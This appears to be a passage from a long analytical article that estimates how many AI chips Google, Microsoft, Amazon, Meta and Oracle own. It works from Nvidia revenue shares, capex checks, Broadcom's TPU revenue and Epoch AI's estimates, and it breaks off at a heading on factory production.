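If the moved company is SpaceX, it bought much more than most estimates suggest. Epoch AI, which counts only the chips in xAI's data centres as they come online, estimates that xAI has about 3% of all the Nvidia computing power sold since 2022. The moved company accounted for about 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Part of the gap comes from timing, because the company made $8.4 billion of its purchases in the quarter to January 2026, too late for most of those chips to be running by the end of 2025.

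The new series also casts some doubt on the list of companies behind Nvidia's older remarks. For the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia put the large cloud providers at just under 50%, but the May version puts Hyperscale, which also includes Meta, at 45%. For the quarter to July 2024, the figures were roughly 45% and 40%. The older label must have covered at least one company that the May version counted elsewhere. Adding the moved company brings Hyperscale to 57% in April 2025, which is enough to include Meta as well as the cloud providers. Epoch AI published its method in April 2026, a month before the first version of the series, so it couldn't make this check.

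### Dividing the hyperscalers' share

Nvidia's figures give only a total for the group, so estimators rely on market research, mainly from Omdia and Bloomberg, for each company's purchases.

Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips each company bought in 2024. The five hyperscalers in its list bought 1,199,000 between them, of which Microsoft's 485,000 is 40.5%. To turn these counts into shares of Nvidia's revenue, Epoch AI assumed that the five companies together made up 45% of it:

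45% × (485,000 ÷ 1,199,000) = 18.2%

In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts directly estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. That total includes gaming chips, which hyperscalers don't buy. Data centres brought in about 88% of it in 2024, so to get shares of data-centre revenue, Epoch AI averaged Bloomberg's estimate with another that also used total revenue, rounded the result and divided it by 0.88.

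| Company | Hoppers bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of total revenue (Omdia, scaled to 45%) | Share of total revenue (Bloomberg) | Share of data-centre revenue (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18.2% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | – | about 5% |

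The agreement between 18.2% and 19% means less than it seems to, because Epoch AI chose 45% partly to match Bloomberg, whose four companies add up to 41.4% without Oracle. In that comparison, only the ratios between companies are independent evidence. Omdia estimates that Microsoft bought 2.2 times as much as Meta and 2.9 times as much as Google, while Bloomberg's ratios are 2.0 and 3.4. But dividing Omdia's 485,000 for Microsoft by Epoch AI's own estimate of about 2.7 million Hoppers sold in 2024 also gives 18%, without using the 45%.

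Meta's purchases are less certain. In January 2024 it announced plans to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, 50% more than Omdia's count and about 12.5% of Epoch AI's total. Meta never confirmed whether it did, and it may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells that year than it had expected.

Omdia's counts can also mislead because Hoppers vary in price. Data Center Dynamics lists the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent at about 230,000 each, slightly ahead of Meta, and Confino described them as Nvidia's next largest customers after Microsoft. Because of export rules, most of their chips were probably H20s, a weakened version. At mid-range 2024 prices, 230,000 H20s cost $2.8 billion, while Meta's 224,000 chips cost $6.3 billion. Epoch AI therefore assigns the weakened versions to Chinese customers separately and divides only Nvidia's other chips among the hyperscalers. It estimates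 that Chinese companies have officially bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia since 2022.

Press reports of individual orders offer a rough check. By August 2024 Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, equal to about 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026. In January 2025 *The Information* reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Some of these orders were cancelled or delayed when the racks overheated, but the four companies also bought Hoppers and B300s.

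### How much does a hyperscaler's discount matter?

If a company accounts for 21% of Nvidia's revenue but pays less per chip than other buyers, it has bought more than 21% of the chips. Epoch AI corrects for this, citing a SemiAnalysis finding that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do.

Let *d* be the discount and *h* the hyperscalers' share of the chips sold. If other customers pay the full price *P*, hyperscalers pay *P*(1 − *d*), and the average price is

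*h* × *P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*) × *P* = *P*(1 − *hd*)

Estimators divide revenue by this average price, but a hyperscaler pays less, so its money buys more chips than the division suggests. The correction is the average price divided by the hyperscaler's price:

(1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at 50% and a 5% discount, this is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With a 10% discount, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore raises each hyperscaler's chip count by 3–6%.

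Nvidia's 50% is a share of revenue, but the formula needs a share of chips. Redoing the algebra with revenue gives 1 ÷ (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)), which comes to 1.03 and 1.05, so the difference hardly matters. Whether the discount will last matters more. Nvidia invests in and supports neoclouds so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate the market, and this may narrow the gap in prices.

Epoch AI makes two more simplifying assumptions. The first is that hyperscalers buy networking equipment in proportion to their chips, although they probably buy slightly more because large clusters need more connections per chip. The second is that hyperscalers buy the same mix of chip models as everyone else. Shipments of Vera Rubin support this so far, since by November 2026 the racks were going to the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius as well as to Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

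### Testing the shares against capital spending

Omdia's and Bloomberg's figures cover 2024 and the very start of 2025. Nvidia's sales have grown so much since then that a buyer's share from that period could now be badly wrong. Capital expenditure (capex), a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, offers a check because the hyperscalers report it every quarter, but they don't report how much of it goes to Nvidia.

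Epoch AI works out how much each company would have paid Nvidia if its share were correct, and asks whether that is a believable portion of its capex. The test works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. The table applies it to Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion for fiscal 2026 and each company's capex for roughly the same period:

| Company | Capex, 2025 | Assumed share of Nvidia's revenue | Implied spending on Nvidia | Portion of capex |
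|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $110bn | 21% | $41bn | 37% |
| Meta | $72bn | 11% | $21bn | 30% |
| Meta | $72bn | 13% | $25bn | 35% |
| Oracle | $35bn | 6% | $12bn | 33% |
| Oracle | $35bn | 7.5% | $15bn | 42% |

Microsoft's result is plausible. The portion was about 30% in 2024, and it should have risen as AI took over the company's spending.

Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to about 13% because 11% looks too low compared with Meta's capital expenditure. In 2024, 11% of that revenue was about $12.7 billion, roughly a third of the $38–40 billion Meta expected to spend in total. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, its Nvidia purchases would have fallen to 30% of its capital expenditure, even though AI was presumably behind most of the rise in that spending. With a 13% share, the proportion rises slightly.

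There is little evidence for that adjustment. Epoch AI's second model, which estimates spending on Nvidia directly from total capex, gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The portion of Meta's capex going to Nvidia could also actually have fallen, because Meta is one of AMD's two largest customers and has installed hundreds of thousands of chips of its own design. A company that starts building several large data centres at once will also spend heavily on construction before it buys the chips to fill them.

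### Why capex says less about Google, Amazon and Oracle

Google spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025, $18 billion more than Meta, yet analysts think Google bought fewer Nvidia chips. Spending on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, can account for the difference. Google paid Broadcom about $12–13 billion for the TPUs alone, and the servers and buildings around them probably cost several times as much. Google's capex is therefore consistent with the analysts' estimates, but also with a share of Nvidia's chips a few percentage points higher or lower.

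Amazon's capex is higher than any other hyperscaler's, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other parts of its retail business, and much of the rest supports its own Trainium chips.

Capex, by contrast, understates Oracle's share. Oracle's capex in the four quarters to November 2025 was about half of Meta's, which suggests that it accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's revenue. But Oracle leases its data centres, and it told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment rather than land, buildings or power. It also said that it pays nothing for the leases until the landlord delivers a finished site. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Oracle's share to 7–8%.

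The estimate that Oracle's share was 7–8% can be checked against its largest project of 2025, a site in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. That share means Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site had about 250,000 H100e installed by September, so about half of Oracle's chips would have gone there. This is believable for a company with other AI customers, such as ByteDance.

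A widely quoted report about the same site fails the test. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. That works out to $100,000 per GPU, about twice the usual price with networking included, and the total exceeds Oracle's entire capex for the year. The $40 billion may cover a larger expansion or the cost of the buildings.

### The shares for 2025

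For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted the analysts' shares until they agreed with Nvidia's remarks on cloud providers and with the capex figures. The last column of this table applies the result to the quarter to October 2025, when Nvidia sold about 1.05 million chips outside China, with 4% added for the discount:

| Company | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share of data-centre revenue, most of 2025 | Chips bought, August–October 2025 |
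|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | about 140,000 |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% | about 100,000 |
| Google | 8% | about 9% | about 100,000 |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | about 80,000 |

For the quarter ending in January 2026, Epoch AI reduced all five shares so they totaled 53%, because Nvidia had reported that the hyperscalers' share had fallen.

Epoch AI chose these shares before it had Nvidia's May series, which can be used to test them. The five shares add up to 59–60% for most of 2025. Nvidia's series gives 58% for the quarter to July and 59% for the quarter to October, and its 54% for the quarter to January 2026 is close to Epoch AI's 53%. The exception is the quarter to April 2025, when the five companies bought $23 billion of Nvidia's equipment by Epoch AI's shares but only $17.6 billion according to Nvidia. The moved company's $4.7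 billion would explain most of the difference if Epoch AI in effect counted that company's purchases as the hyperscalers'. Over the whole fiscal year, the five shares add up to about three percentage points more than Nvidia's figure.

That test covers only the total. The split between Amazon and Google is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI describes starting at 8% for each, moving one point from Google to Amazon because Bloomberg's last figures had Amazon well ahead, and then adding about two points to each because the cloud companies' combined share had risen. These steps would give Amazon 11% and Google 9%, but Epoch AI's summary lists both at about 9%. Two points of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue is almost $4 billion, or more than 70,000 GB300s.

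Both companies greatly expanded their own chip programmes in 2025, which might have reduced their purchases from Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks a share of 5% or less is unlikely for either, because both placed large Blackwell orders and their cloud customers want Nvidia's chips. One analyst it quotes claimed that Google had too few TPUs to fill its data centres and had to buy large numbers of GPUs. A share of 15% is also unlikely, because it would leave Microsoft and Meta with too small a share to match their capital spending.

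### What has changed in 2026?

The hyperscalers are buying far more chips than in 2025, but other buyers have grown faster. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue was $151.9 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, compared with $123.8 billion in all of fiscal 2026. By Nvidia's original definition, the five hyperscalers' share of data-centre revenue was about 50% in the quarter to April 2026. If SpaceX is the company that was moved and Munster's $4.8 billion figure is right, their share was about 49% in the quarter to July.

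No public estimate divides this smaller share among the five. Scaling their 2025 shares down proportionally to total 50% gives Microsoft about 18%, Meta 11%, Amazon and Google 7–8% each, and Oracle 6%. Microsoft would then have paid Nvidia about $48 billion in nine months, more than in the whole previous fiscal year. These figures are only a starting point, because the companies' shares probably haven't all changed by the same proportion.

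Capex can again help distinguish between the possibilities. If Microsoft still spends 37% of its capex with Nvidia, an 18% share would require capex of about $130 billion between February and October 2026, and a 21% share would require about $155 billion. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in all of 2025. The further its capex falls below $155 billion, the less likely it is that Microsoft kept its fifth of Nvidia's sales.

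But leases are making this test less reliable. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's had counted about $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun and so were missing from the big technology companies' balance sheets. That is more than twice the combined 2025 capex of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle.

Suppose a company spends $100 billion, including $35 billion on Nvidia chips and $30 billion on buildings. If it leases the buildings instead, its capex falls to $70 billion and Nvidia's share rises from 35% to 50%, even though the company bought the same chips. An analyst who kept using 35% would miss $10.5 billion of purchases. As more companies lease buildings, as Oracle does, estimators will have to find out how much of each company's capex goes to equipment to compare one year with another.

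A company can also keep chips out of its capex by renting them. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure over time. If investment funds own the chips, the companies using them will report rental costs instead of capex.

### The quarter that nobody has divided up

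Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned around 60% of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2025. xAI held at least 3%, and CoreWeave was probably the sixth-largest owner. Chinese companies held a few per cent more. Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remaining quarter or so.

Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own most of this remainder. This is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's claim, citing a third party, that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave had roughly 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so by its claim those 15 companies together had at most that many. If xAI's 550,000 H100e was 3% of the total, the total was about 18 million and the remainder, a quarter of that, was about 4.5 million. Neoclouds would need more than 2.2 million H100e to hold most of it. Either the rest belongs to neoclouds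 in Asia and the Middle East, or to dozens of very small ones, or other kinds of owners hold more than Epoch AI supposes.

Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue, or about $29 billion, to state-backed "sovereign AI" projects, and listed Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main countries. Private companies, including neoclouds outside the United States, own many of these projects, so adding the sovereign share to the neoclouds' share would count some chips twice. The projects Nvidia announced in August 2026 also involve private companies. In South Korea, for instance, it is working with the telecoms company SK Telecom, the internet company NAVER and the investment firm Brookfield on sites of a gigawatt or more.

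Some companies also buy chips for their own use. Tesla disclosed that it had 120,000 H100e for training its models in September 2025, but did not explain how it converted its chips to H100e. All or most of those chips were probably from Nvidia. The remainder also includes smuggled chips, since smugglers seem to obtain most of them through server makers and small Asian cloud companies.

Nvidia's sales outside Hyperscale are growing quickly. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Kress attributing the growth to sovereign projects, regional neoclouds, and companies that run their own data centres. Together these customers spent $140 billion with Nvidia in the four quarters to October 2026, 42% of its data-centre revenue. CoreWeave is the only one of them that publishes much about its purchases, and it planned to spend $30–35 billion on capex in 2026. Even if all of that had gone to Nvidia, the other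 customers would have bought more than $100 billion of chips and networking equipment, and no public estimate breaks that total down by buyer.

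## How are Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips counted?

Hyperscalers also use AI chips that Nvidia doesn't make, and most of Google's computing power comes from its own chips, called TPUs. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD and 221,000 for Amazon. Google has about 5 million H100e including its TPUs, the most of the five hyperscalers, but it would have about 1.2 million and rank fourth if only Nvidia chips were counted.

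Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys. AMD's accounts combine its AI chips with other products, and Amazon has given a total for only one of its chips. Estimators therefore need a different method for each company, and all three are less reliable than the one used for Nvidia.

### Following Google's money through Broadcom

Google's payments for TPUs are part of the AI semiconductor revenue that Broadcom reports every quarter. That revenue covers networking chips as well as custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Its executives have said on earnings calls that XPUs bring in roughly 65–70% of the total. Epoch AI applies that share to Broadcom's fiscal 2024 total of $12.2 billion, which gives $8–8.5 billion for XPUs. Broadcom's other main XPU customer that year was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Subtracting that leaves $7–7.5 billion for TPUs.

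Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was almost exactly $20 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November. If XPUs made up 65% of that, they brought in about $13 billion. Epoch AI estimated Google's part of the XPU revenue in several ways. Google's capex rose by about 75% in 2025, and if its spending with Broadcom rose as fast, that spending reached $12–13 billion. Estimates that Google accounts for about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue imply about $12 billion, and other analysts' models give $11–13 billion. A figure of $13 billion is hard to believe because it would leave nothing for Meta's chips, but about $12 billion fits all the evidence.

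### What Google pays for a TPU

Google and Broadcom don't publish the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of production. It adds up four components: the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and smaller items such as power delivery, the circuit board and testing. Then it adds Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

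The TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.40, or $12,500. At a 50% margin it would pay $10,000, and at 65% about $14,300.

The estimate is most sensitive to Broadcom's profit margin on custom chips, and evidence about that margin has changed over time. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom consistently described its custom-chip margins as lower than that, and UBS estimated 55%. On an earnings call in early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said margins on AI chips would be fairly consistent with those in the rest of the semiconductor business, which were 68% that quarter. Epoch AI uses a range of 50–65%.

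| TPU | Built mainly for | Production cost | Median price to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | inference | $950–1,400 | $2,700 |
| v5p | training | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | inference | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 |
| v7 | training | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 |

One semiconductor research firm independently estimated $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, all close to these medians, but only $8,000 for the v7. Using Epoch AI's estimates of production costs, that price would leave Broadcom a margin of 31–43%, below even the figure that Tan rejected. *The Information* reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000, so $8,000 is probably too low. If $8,000 were right, Google would have received 50% more v7s for the same money.

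### Which TPUs did the money buy?

If Google spent $3 billion on TPUs in one quarter, it could buy about 1.1 million v5es, 730,000 v6es, 500,000 v5ps or 250,000 v7s. Broadcom's revenue would be the same in every case, so an estimator also has to know which generations the factories were making.

Epoch AI understands that TPU production switches quickly from one chip to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Google has parallel lines of inference and training chips. The v6e replaced the v5e on the inference line in late 2024 with hardly any overlap, and the v5p continued on the training line until the v7 entered production in the second half of 2025. Production also starts before Google announces a chip. Broadcom was making the v5e in meaningful numbers several months before Google previewed it in August 2023. Estimates based on launch dates would therefore place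 each generation too late.

Epoch AI learned much of this from conversations with TPU experts and analysts, which outsiders can't check. In January 2026, such feedback led it to revise its model. The new version puts the newer chips earlier, assumes v5e production ended by the end of 2024, and uses a lower range for Broadcom's margin. These changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their combined computing power by 36%, so the average TPU in the new version is about 29% more powerful than in the old one.

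The change in units is small, probably because two larger changes partly cancel out. Newer chips cost more, so the same money buys fewer of them, but lower margins reduce the price of every chip. At the middle of the new margin range, Google pays about 6% less for the same chip than at the middle of the old one, and the cut for 2023 is larger.

The 36% revision matters a lot for the ranking of owners. Epoch AI now estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to 3.73 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.07 to 4.55 million. Without the revision, the estimate would have been around 2.7 million, which is below the interval. The difference is about as much computing power as Oracle owns. Because one round of expert comments moved the estimate that far, the interval is best read as a minimum for the real uncertainty.

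The number of chips is easier to check. Google took delivery of roughly 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Dividing Google's spending by that number gives an average price of about $3,600 in 2024 and $6,000 in 2025. The 2024 average is between the prices of the v5e and the v5p, the two chips that Epoch AI thinks Google mostly bought that year. The 2025 average fits a mixture of v6es and v5ps with some v7s.

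### What do Broadcom's 2026 results imply?

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue rose 221% in a year to $16.7 billion in the quarter ending 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026). Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026).

If XPUs still made up 65–70% of this revenue, Broadcom earned $10.9–11.7 billion from them in the August quarter, nearly as much as Google spent on TPUs in all of fiscal 2025. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, which would make Google's share of the quarter $8.5–9.1 billion. At $12,000 each, that would buy 700,000 to 760,000 v7s.

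This estimate is much rougher than those for 2025. Both percentages are old. The 65–70% comes from Broadcom's remarks in earlier years, and the 78% was a forecast. Each percentage point of error in the XPU share shifts the result by about 11,000 chips, and each point of error in Google's share shifts it by about 9,000. The main difficulty is that Google is no longer the only buyer of TPUs.

### TPUs that Google doesn't own

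Until the end of 2025, Google owned all the TPUs that Broadcom delivered, including those it rented to Anthropic and other cloud customers, so Broadcom's deliveries showed how many Google owned. Then, in late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s directly from Broadcom.

On Broadcom's call in March 2026, Tan said the company was "off to a very good start in 2026" on a gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic. Epoch AI takes this to mean that Broadcom aims to deliver one gigawatt during the year and may have started in January. To convert a gigawatt into chips, it multiplies the v7's rated power of 960 watts by 1.7 to allow for the rest of the server and other computing equipment. That gives roughly 1,700 watts per chip:

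1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,700 W ≈ 600,000 chips

These would provide about 1.4 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the total Anthropic was renting at the end of 2025. Some analysts expect Broadcom to ship over 4 million TPUs in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic will own 10–20% of the year's production.

The dollar and power figures imply different numbers of chips, however. Dividing $21 billion by 600,000 chips gives $35,000 per chip, almost three times what Google pays. At Google's price, $21 billion would buy about 1.75 million v7s, which would need about three gigawatts. Broadcom may be selling Anthropic complete racks, including networking and other components, or part of the order may be for delivery after 2026. Anthropic may also pay more per chip than Google, which designed the chip, but that alone is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

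An estimator who ignores these orders credits Anthropic's chips to Google. They also overcount the chips, because dividing Anthropic's payments by the price Google pays per TPU counts spending on racks and cables as extra TPUs. If Broadcom recorded all $21 billion as XPU revenue, this method would add 1.75 million v7s, or 4 million H100e, to Google's stock, more than all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

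Anthropic also continues to rent TPUs from Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a further multi-gigawatt deal with Google in April. Some of the TPUs Anthropic uses will therefore count as Google's and some as its own. Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Tan told analysts in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming hyperscalers.

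### How an estimate of Trainium2 came out 80% too high

Outsiders can't track Amazon's chips through a supplier's revenue the way they track Google's TPUs through Broadcom's. Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from TPUs. Epoch AI's first estimate of Trainium2, published in January 2026, therefore started from data center buildings.

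Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic and filled with Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI tracks two of the sites using satellite images and Amazon's statements. It estimated that at the end of 2025 the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 Trainium2s and the site in Madison, Mississippi, about 320,000, for a total of just over a million.

Amazon has other Trainium2s elsewhere, so Epoch AI scaled this number up using two shares. It assumed that Rainier held 70–85% of the Trainium2s that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. With the middle of both ranges, the calculation is

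1.03 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million

The model Epoch AI now documents gives a median of 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. In January, Epoch AI published a higher estimate of 2.5 million.

On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure may describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could add an error of about 10%, far less than the gap between Amazon's figure and its own estimate. In March it cut its estimate by 44% to 1.4 million chips, or from about 1.64 million to 0.92 million H100e.

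The two shares explain much of the error. If the sites held 1.03 million chips, they had 74% of all Trainium2s. The highest values in Epoch AI's ranges give 77% (0.85 × 0.90), and the middle values give 58%. Reaching 2.5 million requires the lowest values, which give 42% (0.70 × 0.60). There were already signs that the true share was high. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s had grown 150% in the quarter when Rainier was coming online, and SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user. Because the estimate divides by both shares, guessing each too low inflates the result twice.

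The site counts may be wrong too. Amazon confirmed "nearly" 500,000 Trainium2s in Indiana by October 2025. Using 500,000 instead of 714,000 brings the two sites to 820,000, and dividing that by the middle shares gives 1.4 million, which matches Amazon's total. The match doesn't prove that 714,000 is too high, because Amazon was still adding chips after October and planned to reach a million by the end of the year.

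Epoch AI's timeline gives a better reason for doubt. After the correction, it estimated that Amazon had received about 300,000 Trainium2s in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, but also that the two Rainier sites alone had 750,000 by the middle of 2025. That leaves none for Amazon's own products or for the machines that Anthropic used before Rainier opened. Either Amazon received its chips earlier than Epoch AI thinks or the sites held fewer of them. Epoch AI has kept its counts, and in September 2026 it still estimated that Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2s. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon hasn't published official specifications for the chip. Its estimate of 871 watts per Trainium2, including other computing equipment, could therefore be wrong, which would also make any conversion between a site's power and its number of chips wrong.

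An earlier, simpler estimate was closer. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Adding the 300,000 from 2024 gives 1.4 million.

Amazon's disclosure doesn't cover its other chips. Epoch AI leaves out the Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, because the only useful figure was Morgan Stanley's old forecast of 180,000. For the first Trainium and the Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, estimates for 2024 range from about 200,000 (based on SemiAnalysis) to about a million (based on Omdia). These chips are about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would provide at most a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

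Amazon's stock of chips has certainly grown since. Under the deal it signed in April 2026, Amazon aims to bring a gigawatt of Trainium chips online for Anthropic during the year. A gigawatt would power about 1.1 million Trainium2s at 871 watts each, but many of the new chips will probably be Trainium3s, and nobody outside Amazon knows what proportion.

### AMD's thin evidence

AMD sells its Instinct GPUs on the open market, so Epoch AI estimates their number the same way as Nvidia's, by dividing revenue by price. But AMD reports Instinct revenue together with revenue from its EPYC server CPUs. It has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that its MI300 chips earned more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For most other quarters, Epoch AI has to guess Instinct's share.

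In the third quarter of 2025, for example, AMD's data-centre revenue was $4.34 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes 40–53%, or $1.7–2.3 billion, to Instinct chips. If all the Instinct revenue had come from the new MI350X, at about $23,500 each, AMD would have sold between 74,000 and 98,000 chips. Some of it came from older, cheaper models, so the actual number was higher by an unknown amount. One of these, the MI325X, sold poorly, and Epoch AI estimates its price at $10,000 to $20,000.

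Evidence about the buyers is weaker still and comes mainly from one firm, Omdia. It estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about 50% of AMD's MI300X chips, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the shares for Meta and Microsoft as high-end estimates, because two buyers rarely account for 80% of a market. Omdia reported figures for only four large customers, so it may have missed sales to smaller ones.

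Epoch AI found no comparable breakdown for 2025, so it used Omdia's estimates of each customer's share from the year before and widened the uncertainty. Its range for Meta's share is 30% to 60%. It kept Oracle's share at about 10%, which seems consistent with the company's announced plans for clusters of 50,000 MI450X and 30,000 MI355X chips. Before dividing up the chips, it excluded the MI300A, which AMD sells mainly for scientific supercomputers, and $390 million of MI308X chips sold to China.

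The resulting error is large for estimates of AMD chips but modest for the hyperscalers' totals. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 458,000 H100e of AMD chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 344,000 to 614,000. That interval's width is about 12% of Meta's total stock. Meta is most exposed to this uncertainty, since AMD provides about a fifth of its computing power.

### Why are Maia and MTIA missing?

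Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, called Maia and MTIA. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its totals because Microsoft and Meta have far fewer of them than Google has TPUs or Amazon has Trainiums, and because the two companies publish little about them.

Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Most are probably the first two versions, which have a small fraction of an H100's speed. If Meta had 300,000 of them and each were a tenth as fast as an H100, they would add 30,000 H100e, or a little over 1% of its total AI computing power. Microsoft has said even less about its Maia chips. Epoch AI thinks that all the chip families it leaves out, including Intel's Gaudi and those of start-ups such as Cerebras, make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

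Leaving out chips such as Meta's MTIA will become harder to justify if those programmes grow. Meta buys its MTIA chips through Broadcom, so larger orders would also make it harder to estimate Google's share of Broadcom's revenue.

### How much does each hyperscaler own?

The table combines all these estimates for the end of 2025, the latest date that Epoch AI's ownership data covers. The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI's September 2026 model. Those for the other three come from its April release, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The shares are fractions of a world total of about 20 million H100e.

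| Company | AI chips owned (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | about 25% | TPU 3.73 million, Nvidia 1.23 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | – | about 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | – | about 12% | Nvidia, Trainium2 about 0.9 million |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.87–2.84 million | about 11% | Nvidia 1.84 million, AMD 0.46 million |
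| Oracle | just over 1 million | – | about 5% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| All five | about 14.3 million | – | 71% | |

The five companies' combined share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Elsewhere Epoch AI says it rose from about 60% to "about two-thirds". A data error probably explains the difference. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, the second time under unnamed owners, which inflated the world total by around a million H100e. Adding that million back lowers the share from 71% to about 67%.

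Epoch AI uses "owned" loosely, without strict legal or financial criteria, and credits a company with chips that outside investors partly own.

The table is already badly out of date, especially for Google. Broadcom earned about $27.5 billion from AI semiconductors in the six months to August 2026, more than in all of fiscal 2025. Its AI revenue was growing faster than Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Google's share of the world's computing power has probably risen since the end of 2025, unless Anthropic and Broadcom's other customers account for most of the growth.

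## Can factory and component data confirm the totals?

Factory data support the overall size of the totals but can't settle the smaller disagreements about them. Every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CoWoS packaging and processor wafers from the most advanced production lines, and few factories make any of these. Chipmakers can't sell more chips than the supply of these components allows, whatever buyers paid. In 2025, for example, worldwide HBM sales were about $35 billion. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, which cost about $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte. Even if Nvidia had bought all the HBM sold that year, it could have made only about 8 million B300s.

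Epoch AI built a component model partly to check its own sales estimates, according to its *AI chip components documentation*. For 2024 and 2025, the model compares factory production of each component with the amount needed for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon chips.

### How much did the factories produce?

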